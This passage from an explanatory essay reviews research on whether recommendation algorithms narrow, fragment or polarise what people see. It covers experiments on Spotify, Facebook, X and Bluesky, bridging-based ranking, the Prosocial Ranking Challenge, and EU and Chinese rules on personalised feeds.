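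Political content in the accounts' feeds jumped after the first day and then declined over the week, though it stayed above the neutral level. It might have stayed high for a real viewer who skipped everything except politics. Accounts created later in the campaign received more content from their own side, but a feedback loop within an account can't explain that trend, because each account was new.

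### Music, podcasts and shopping

Evidence of narrowing is easier to find outside politics. Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that Spotify users who relied more on recommendations heard less varied music. Users whose taste broadened over time also came to choose more of their music themselves. These are correlations and don't show that recommendations caused the narrowing, since people with narrow tastes may be happier to let the software choose.

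David Holtz and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on Spotify with about 900,000 users. Some received podcast recommendations based on the music they played, while the others saw podcasts popular with people of their age and sex. Personalisation raised podcast listening by 29 per cent. It made each person's selection about 12 per cent less varied, but the selection across all listeners about 6 per cent more varied. This fits the isolation argument, which predicts that individuals will narrow and move apart from one another. Part of the divergence comes from the comparison, because people who see the same list of popular podcasts are bound to have more in common.

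Simulations of shopping give a different result. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two older recommenders, which score each item separately, with two *generative* ones. A generative recommender represents each product as a short string of codes and generates the string piece by piece, as a language model generates a sentence. Language models simulated about 5,000 buyers of office products and 19,000 buyers of toys. In each of 15 rounds, each buyer picked one product from a list of five, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the choices.

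The variety of categories in buyers' lists fell in most of the tests. It generally fell more slowly with the generative recommenders, and for one of them it rose at one level of detail. Real shoppers get bored, receive presents and walk past shop windows, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about actual shops.

### When readers hold the controls

In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested Pariser's hopes for user control, and Sunstein's doubts about it, on 102 Americans recruited in late 2021. Each participant voted 30 articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half could also see what the system had inferred about their politics and interests, and change it with sliders.

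The researchers scored each article from −2 (extremely liberal) to +2 (extremely conservative) and measured extremeness as the average distance from zero. Among people whose recommendations were most extreme at the start, those with sliders reduced extremeness by 0.40, while it barely changed for those without. Among people whose recommendations were mildest at the start, those with sliders increased extremeness by 0.15, while it fell by 0.12 for those without. Readers seemed to be steering towards a level of partisanship they preferred, whether they started above or below it.

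Political variety fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. News can be moderate and still all come from the same place on the political spectrum. Participants with sliders reported noticing their bubble, as Pariser expected, but having control didn't make their reading more varied, which is what Sunstein expected. But each of these subgroups had only about 17 people, and the differences in extremeness between them would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

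### Do different people's feeds have less in common?

People make this second claim much more often than researchers measure it. In the largest study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), González-Bailón and colleagues used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news people could have seen, the news they saw and the news they engaged with. The audiences were highly segregated by ideology, and the segregation increased at each step. It was also lopsided, and the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes some conservative users as being in a bubble of their own.

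*Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, disputes that the ranking algorithm was responsible for any of the increase. Part of the difficulty is that how divided an audience looks depends on whether researchers count by source or by story. If a newspaper publishes one story that only liberals read and another that only conservatives read, and both have the same number of readers, its audience is perfectly mixed when counted by newspaper but completely divided when counted by story. Messing argues that much earlier research counted by source and so understated how divided audiences are. Neither side denies that liberals and conservatives on Facebook were reading different news, but they disagree about how much the algorithm contributed.

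In X's chronological feed, conservative posts made up 52.4 per cent of political content for Republicans and independents and 5.4 per cent for Democrats, a gap of 47 points. In the algorithmic feed, the gap was about 45 points. By this rough measure, the algorithm gave both groups' feeds a political slant without dividing them further, because it shifted both in the same direction and brought them slightly closer together.

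A more direct measure compares what pairs of users see. Yang and colleagues used the *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across them. If two people each receive five products and share one, the similarity is 1/9, or 0.11. If they share two, it is 2/8, or 0.25. After 15 rounds, these were the average similarities:

| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys |
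|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Older | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Older | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally make users less alike, although OneRec ended with the most overlap between users on toys. They treat high overlap as a symptom of an information cocoon, since everybody ends up with the same few products. Someone worried about fragmentation would welcome high overlap. A platform that moved towards generative recommenders could therefore report that it had weakened information cocoons when it had also left its users with fewer products in common.

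Shared items are also a poor measure of shared knowledge. Two people could each watch 50 videos about the same flood and have a similarity of zero because none of the videos were the same. If they both watched one video of a dancing dog, their similarity would rise, but they would know no more of the same events. Ibrahim and colleagues logged about 284,000 recommendations of 176,000 different videos, so the average video appeared 1.6 times across all their accounts. This is partly because most of the accounts ran in different weeks, but even two people with identical interests will seldom see the same videos on a platform that has so many. To study fragmentation, researchers would need to test whether people learn of the same events and accept the same basic facts.

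### Experiments on opinions

The evidence on harm comes mostly from experiments that made feeds less personalised or less like-minded and tested whether attitudes changed. Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation, even though people spent much less time on the platforms. The Niskanen Center describes a related experiment in which removing reshared posts from people's feeds did not change their attitudes either.

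Nyhan and colleagues tested the isolation argument more directly. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they reduced how much content from like-minded friends, pages and groups Facebook showed to half of 23,377 volunteers. The average participant in the treated group saw 92 items from like-minded sources out of 255 a day, compared with 143 out of 267 in the comparison group. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the freed space, and the share from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent.

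The experiment did not detectably change any of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. It was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. People also partly counteracted the change by engaging with a higher proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw and a lower proportion of the opposing ones.

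*Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) concludes that these studies expose the limits of adjusting feeds to reduce polarisation. The studies don't rule out that feeds have polarised people. The participants had already used Facebook for years, and the experiments lasted three months during a bitter election, when people's minds are hard to change. For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they note that increasing it might have had a larger effect. Meta staff worked on the studies, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

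Liu, Hu and colleagues tested the effects of brief exposure to slanted recommendations. They built a site that resembled YouTube and had people watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more, taken from YouTube's real recommendations. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the four were evenly split. To test the idea that YouTube leads viewers down a "rabbit hole", a separate experiment showed people sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level of extremity.

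Across four experiments with 8,883 people, slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their views. The first video did shift the opinions of some moderates, so the method could detect persuasion. The experiments, which used sessions of 15 to 30 minutes, are good evidence that an evening on YouTube does not radicalise ordinary viewers, but weak evidence about the effects of a year of viewing or about the few people who might be most susceptible.

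### Switching X's algorithm on and off

These studies had taken the algorithm away from people who were used to it, but none had given it to people who weren't. Gauthier and colleagues did both in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement.

The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. The researchers estimated the effect of switching the algorithm on from the 1,206 who began with the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off from the other 3,759.

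| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
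| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

The figures in the middle column are unlikely to be due to chance, but all of those in the last column easily could be. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. If switching it off had reversed the effect of switching it on, that would have shown clearly, because the group that had it switched off was the larger one.

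Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. It looks more like a change in what people already open to conservative arguments thought about that summer's news than a conversion of opponents.

### Why switching off did not undo switching on

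Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation based on whom people follow. The algorithmic feed shows posts from accounts a user hasn't chosen to follow, and it favoured conservative content and political activists. Some users liked what they saw and followed those accounts, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too.

Suppose a woman on the chronological feed follows 40 accounts, none of them activists. She switches to the algorithmic feed, comes across three conservative activists and follows them. When she switches back, her chronological feed still includes those three accounts. A man who has always used the algorithmic feed made such choices years ago, so turning it off stops the recommendations, but he still follows the accounts he found through them.

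Gauthier and colleagues checked this using the chronological feeds that people had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, conservative accounts supplied 9 percentage points more of the posts in those feeds, a 60 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about 15 per cent of posts to 24 per cent. The groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) found that who followed whom depended on when recommendations began. This makes the same mechanism plausible, though Koley and Digrajkar describe their numbers as illustrative.

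This changes how to interpret the result of Guess and colleagues. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed and what they believed, switching to a chronological feed might change nothing, even if the algorithm's original effect was large. Gauthier and colleagues add that political polarisation fell when people left Facebook altogether in 2018 and so also stopped seeing posts there from the accounts they followed.

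The explanation fits Nyhan and colleagues' experiment less well. They reduced posts from like-minded friends and pages that people already followed, so those connections can't have kept the feed unchanged. Either people's opinions were already fixed, or the drop in like-minded content from 54 to 36 per cent was too small, or such content on Facebook never had much effect. The X experiment also doesn't support the claim that algorithms make people hate their opponents, because seven weeks with the algorithm switched on didn't have that effect either.

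### What independent experts made of it

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four researchers not involved in the experiment, all of whom considered it rigorous. Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra cautioned that a seven-week experiment can't show the effects of years of exposure, and that results might differ in other countries. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that the experiment covered only people who already used X often, and that the company constantly changes the algorithm.

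Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome argued that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in America in 2023 happened to be conservative content. The shift in opinion may therefore be a by-product of competition for attention. With different users or a different news cycle, the same algorithm could push opinion the other way. That would matter for judging X's motives, but it wouldn't change how much opinion shifted.

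The most serious doubt, which Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo raised and the researchers concede, concerns the comparison between the two groups. People had chosen their original feeds rather than being randomly assigned to them. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may also have differed in ways that no survey recorded, such as a stronger wish for control. Such people might react more to an algorithm. The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but unrecorded differences could still explain it. This doubt doesn't affect the finding that switching on changed opinions, which rests on random assignment within one group.

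### Studies that could settle the three claims

To test whether algorithms narrow what people see, a platform could randomly assign new users to either a personalised feed or a feed of items popular across the country. It would do this on the day they join, before any algorithm has influenced whom they follow. Researchers would count the topics and viewpoints each person saw over a year. They would also need to ask some people to look for variety, as Feng and colleagues did with simulated users.

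The same trial could test divergence if researchers paired people at random within each group and asked both members of each pair, every month, which events they had heard of and what they believed had happened. If pairs with personalised feeds agreed on fewer events and facts than pairs with the other feed, personalisation would be fragmenting their shared knowledge, even if they had never watched the same video. A third group without the app would show whether either feed left people with less in common than television and newspapers do.

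Harm is harder to test because people talk to one another. If half of a town's residents have personalised feeds, the other half will hear at work about what those feeds show. Researchers would therefore have to assign whole towns or universities to one feed or the other, then measure affective polarisation, political knowledge and willingness to work with opponents. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 12,500 people even when each person is assigned separately, and many more when whole towns are. At the end, everyone would get the same feed for several months so that researchers could see which differences lasted.

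## What happens when feeds are ranked for something other than engagement?

The large experiments on Facebook and X either replaced engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed or reduced posts from like-minded sources. A company could instead keep its ranking software but change what it ranks for, favouring posts that users say they value, that political opponents both approve of, or that contain no insults. If the woman with the video app could remove everything she disliked, she might enjoy her feed more but hear less from people who disagree with her.

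### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to find out whether people valued the tweets the engagement-based algorithm chose for them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

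The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

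A difference of 0.47 means that the average algorithmic tweet was angrier than roughly 68 per cent of the chronological ones. Users valued the average algorithmic tweet more than about 52 per cent of the chronological ones, hardly any improvement. Among political tweets, the figure was only about 43 per cent. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithmic feed kept people on the platform longer.

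Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, since companies keep the versions of an algorithm that bring people back. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Because readers may misjudge an author's tone, especially when they dislike the author's politics, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels led to similar conclusions.

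### A feed built from stated preferences

The researchers then used each person's answers to build a third feed. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty.

This feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell mainly because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

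Suppose a left-leaning reader's feed contains ten political tweets, of which three attack the right, two attack the left and five attack nobody. She rejects the two attacks on the left, and polite tweets from her own side replace them. Her feed now contains three attacks instead of five, but all three target the right. A company that counted only attacks would report a 40 per cent improvement. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the stated-preference and engagement-based feeds in how readers felt about either side.

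A small change in how the researchers broke ties gave a better result. Many tweets tied because people had only three possible answers. If a reader wants six tweets, is indifferent to eight and rejects six, her answers fill only six of the ten places, and the eight tied tweets compete for the other four. The researchers had first broken ties at random. When they favored tweets that were not hostile instead, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. A company could therefore pursue some social aims without showing users anything they like less.

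The re-ranking was an exploratory analysis, and nobody used the resulting feeds. It had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, while a platform could draw on millions. Because the set was so small and half of it was chosen for engagement, it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents.

Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan found the opposite on Facebook in *Automating Automaticity* (2023). According to Milli and colleagues, that study found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preferences showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own race or religion on impulse but favour their own political side deliberately. If so, ranking by stated preferences would reduce some kinds of in-group bias in feeds and reinforce others.

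### How bridging works

*Bridging-based ranking* aims to increase understanding and trust between opposing groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that designers usually put this into practice through *diverse approval*, which ranks a post highly if people who normally disagree both approve of it. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives a simple formula:

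score = the lowest approval rate in any group

Suppose a town has 80 drivers and 20 cyclists, who vote on three posts.

| Post | Drivers who approve | Cyclists who approve | Total | Lower rate | Rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about cyclists | 72 (90%) | 1 (5%) | 73 | 5% | 0.045 |
| Plan for more parking and a few bicycle racks | 64 (80%) | 8 (40%) | 72 | 40% | 0.32 |
| Map of potholes | 40 (50%) | 12 (60%) | 52 | 50% | 0.30 |

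A feed that counts approvals puts the joke first, but the bridging formula puts it last and the pothole map first. Some systems instead multiply the groups' approval rates. That would put the parking plan first, because strong approval from drivers makes up for weaker approval from cyclists.

X already uses bridging in Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to misleading posts. To simplify slightly, X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of politics rate it as helpful. Wojcik and colleagues (2022) explain in *Birdwatch* (the feature's original name) that the algorithm places people and notes along a continuous range of opinion rather than sorting people into groups. It can then separate the support a note gets because of its slant from the support it would get anyway.

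For example, suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate a note, and 90 per cent of the left-leaning raters and 10 per cent of the right-leaning raters find it helpful. Overall, 74 per cent approve, but a rater midway between the two groups would have about a 50 per cent chance of approving. A note that 60 per cent of each group finds helpful should therefore score higher, even though fewer people approve of it. Wojcik and colleagues report survey evidence that the algorithm was better than a non-bridging one at selecting notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful.

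Context notes are a favourable case for diverse approval because people are judging whether a short factual statement is helpful. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say there is limited evidence that diverse approval achieves its wider aim. They also distinguish diverse approval from showing people more posts from the other side, which some research suggests may increase affective polarisation.

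*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging can work on a large scale without a platform or government openly deciding which opinions to favour. That is an advantage over a team of editors, but someone still has to decide which disagreements matter. A post that drivers and cyclists both enjoy, for example, may insult pedestrians. Bridging can also bury a justified complaint. If drivers regularly block the cycle lane, a post saying so may please every cyclist and no driver, which would give it a score of zero.

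One remedy is to reserve some space for groups that the majority would outvote. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a method that fills places one at a time. After each opinion is chosen, some of its supporters count as represented, and later places go to opinions that are popular among the rest. With five places and 100 people, each place could represent 20 people, so the cyclists' complaint could get a place after the drivers had theirs. The feed would contain less common ground but give a better picture of what people in the town think.

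### A week with less hostility on X

Bridging selects posts to promote, but a platform could also demote posts that seem likely to divide people, whoever wrote them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X during the 2024 American election campaign, without the company's help.

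A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party, opposition to cooperation between parties and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. In one experiment, the researchers moved these posts far down participants' feeds for a week, and in a parallel experiment they added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

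People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science* in 2025, reports a shift of about two points in either direction and no detectable difference between the parties. In-feed surveys also showed that anger changed by about five points and sadness by about four on 100-point scales, but these changes had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

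The shift in warmth was two degrees out of 100, which Piccardi and colleagues compare to about three years of rising hostility in the United States. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the group that became warmer ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny. The study did not show how long the change lasted. But most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

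The result differs from those on Facebook, where reducing like-minded posts did not detectably change how people felt about opponents. This may be because like-minded posts include holiday photographs and polite arguments, while this experiment targeted hostility.

The researchers found no significant effect on how often people liked or shared posts, or on how long they spent on X. But people with less hostile feeds liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group. The experiment was too small to rule out a real drop of that size, about a sixth, which would matter to most platforms.

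### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. A panel of experts had chosen three of the alternatives in a competition, and the researchers added the other two.

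| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also demoted insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No clear effect |
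| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | No clear effect |
| Add News | Added news on topics that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. That equals two and a half years of the usual increase in the United States, which has averaged only 0.6 degrees a year. The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as a benefit.

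Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Even people who had news added to their feeds did no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

The result for polarisation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers had planned ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would reach that level by chance. Of the more than 17,000 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 completed the final survey. The groups dropped out at similar rates, so this shouldn't have biased the comparison much, but people who keep such an extension for months may differ from ordinary users.

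The experiment was too small to show that the two rankings with clear effects worked better than the others. It was also not a decisive test of the bridging formula, because Diverse Approval relied on a language model's estimates of what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value. The researchers did not systematically check those estimates against real people's reactions.

The effects on use were small. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own algorithm had not already maximised the time people spent there. The team concludes that companies can't assume that every improvement for society will reduce the time people spend on their platforms.

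People did report slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of added news and challenges to stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about political opponents may be dispiriting even when it reduces hostility, and acknowledges that the team did little testing with users beforehand. Demoting hostile content reduced polarisation without significantly worsening user experience. People may object less to seeing fewer insults than to seeing news they didn't ask for.

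The team gives good reasons why a platform might achieve more than the extension did. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Users who become less hostile may also share less hostile material, and politicians and journalists might write differently if constructive posts reached more people. But writers also learn to imitate whatever an algorithm rewards, so a platform that promoted compassion might get more posts that merely sound compassionate.

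### Turning down the loudest accounts

Another approach is to limit the reach of people who post constantly. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed was chronological, one ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one reduced the influence of extreme users. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers knew exactly how each one worked.

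The engagement-based feed showed people about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed did before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. People using the engagement-based feed thought their network was more hostile to political opponents, but they didn't post, like or share differently. The feed that limited extreme users showed people less outrage and toxic content than the engagement-based feed did, and it made people enjoy Bluesky more after the election.

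People using the two feeds also differed in how accurately they judged what others found acceptable, but the university's accounts disagree about the direction of the error. In the press release, Brady says that people with the engagement-based feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, they erred in the opposite direction, thinking others were less tolerant of toxic language than those others really were. In that article, Brady suggests that people see toxic posts attract criticism and conclude that others disapprove.

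The accounts also differ on how neutral the redesigned feed was. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that the feed made no decision about content and only gave users a more even voice. According to the press release, it was also designed to make toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. A platform that only limited its most prolific accounts could defend itself more easily against charges of bias, although prolific users with unpopular opinions might still call the limits censorship.

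Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment lasted only two months. Still, its result for enjoyment suggests that some feeds can be better for both users and political debate.

### Agreement and accuracy

Less hostility doesn't make people better informed. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) compared rankings by what people believed after reading the posts. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 1,000 then stated their beliefs about the topics before and after seeing feeds of three posts.

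The researchers compared five ways of choosing the posts: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, and by how much a post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs. They call the last one *intelligence-based ranking*.

Showing people posts approved by their own side left them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method, yet they rated these posts favourably and found them insightful. This is a serious problem for item surveys, because someone may honestly say that a post taught her something when it actually misled her.

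Bridging-based ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking made some factual judgements more accurate. Burton and colleagues describe the support for both effects as partial, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) adds that the effects varied greatly by topic. The feeds were also very small, with three posts each, and the researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards.

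Agreement and accuracy can conflict. Suppose 60 cyclists were injured in a town last year, and drivers guess 20 while cyclists guess 60. Posts that bring both groups to 40 would make them agree, but both would be wrong. Posts that move drivers to 50 and leave cyclists at 60 would make beliefs more accurate but leave some disagreement. A platform would have to decide which matters more. Intelligence-based ranking also requires a way to check whether beliefs have become more accurate, which is possible for a forecast or an injury count but not for a dispute about religion.

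### Who should choose the aim?

The obvious approach is to let each user choose what her feed is ranked for, since she has to live with it. This largely avoids the charge of paternalism and lets different people try different aims. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source recommendation software that would let Bluesky users choose or create such feeds.

The stated-preference feed on Twitter suggests that if people could choose how their feeds are ranked, they might, at least in politics, remove posts by their opponents but keep posts that insult those opponents. If most people choose feeds that make them hostile, their hostility also affects people who chose polite feeds. And since few people change their settings, whoever chooses the default decides for almost everyone.

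Platforms know their own systems best and can test changes quickly. No regulator could have acted as fast as X did when it changed a reply weight to reduce ragebait. But a company can reverse such a change just as quickly, and keep its test results secret. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time spent rose on X but fell on Facebook, so companies may differ in their incentive to adopt a less divisive feed. The University of Copenhagen reports that Burton and his colleagues think regulation may be necessary if platforms resist alternatives that threaten their income.

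A platform could ask the public instead, for example by having a representative panel choose between tested rankings. A panel can consider effects on other people that an individual user would ignore, and it has no advertising to sell. But choosing the panel can amount to choosing the feed. *Cura* (2023) describes a system that selects posts based on the votes of chosen curators. When its designers applied different groups of curators to the same posts, the feeds differed greatly, and each matched its curators' tastes. A random sample would avoid deliberate bias, but a national majority might still choose an aim that serves a minority badly.

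### European and Chinese rules

Lawmakers can set rules that apply across platforms, and both the European Union and China require services to let users opt out of personalised recommendations. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. Article 17 of China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, in force since March 2022, requires services to offer either an option that doesn't target a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. It also requires them to let users choose or delete the tags used to describe them.

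The Chinese rules go further and set aims for the feed itself. Article 6 requires services to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". Article 8 bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and Article 12 encourages services to remove duplicate content and break up runs of similar items. In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies began a campaign whose targets included information cocoons. They told platforms to recommend more varied content and not to push very similar content to keep users hooked.

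European law doesn't specify what a good mixture of posts would be. The duty to reduce risks, which is the basis for the addictive-design cases, also covers elections and public debate, but the right to an unprofiled feed leaves the choice to the user. That right doesn't guarantee that users will see a variety of posts or anything in common with other people. One platform may satisfy it with posts from followed accounts, and another with videos that are popular nationally. Followed accounts may all share the user's opinions. A list of popular videos gives people more in common, but it may be full of arguments in car parks.

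There is little public evidence about the effects of either law. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had to make the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier to choose and keep users' choice in place. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled version. People with self-control problems benefit little from a right to an unprofiled feed if they have to choose it again at every visit.

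Experiments give some indirect evidence about the European approach. About a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had already chosen the chronological feed, so a visible option can attract many people. But the experiments on X and Facebook suggest that switching to a chronological feed barely changes political attitudes. Companies might lose some activity. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that moving all users to a chronological feed would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average, although engagement would rise in about a third of months.

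For China, the most useful evidence would be a comparison of ordinary users' feeds before and after the campaign, by researchers independent of the platforms and the government. Even if variety had increased, that would not show that people were better informed, because a feed can cover many topics and still include only approved accounts of an event. Bridging and intelligence-based ranking both depend on people being free to post what others would rather not hear, and a duty to promote mainstream values works against that freedom.

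European lawmakers face a milder form of the same objection. If they wrote bridging into law, they would have to say which groups platforms should bring together, and future governments could change the list. If they only give users a choice, they avoid taking that power but depend on people finding the setting and wanting a less divisive feed.
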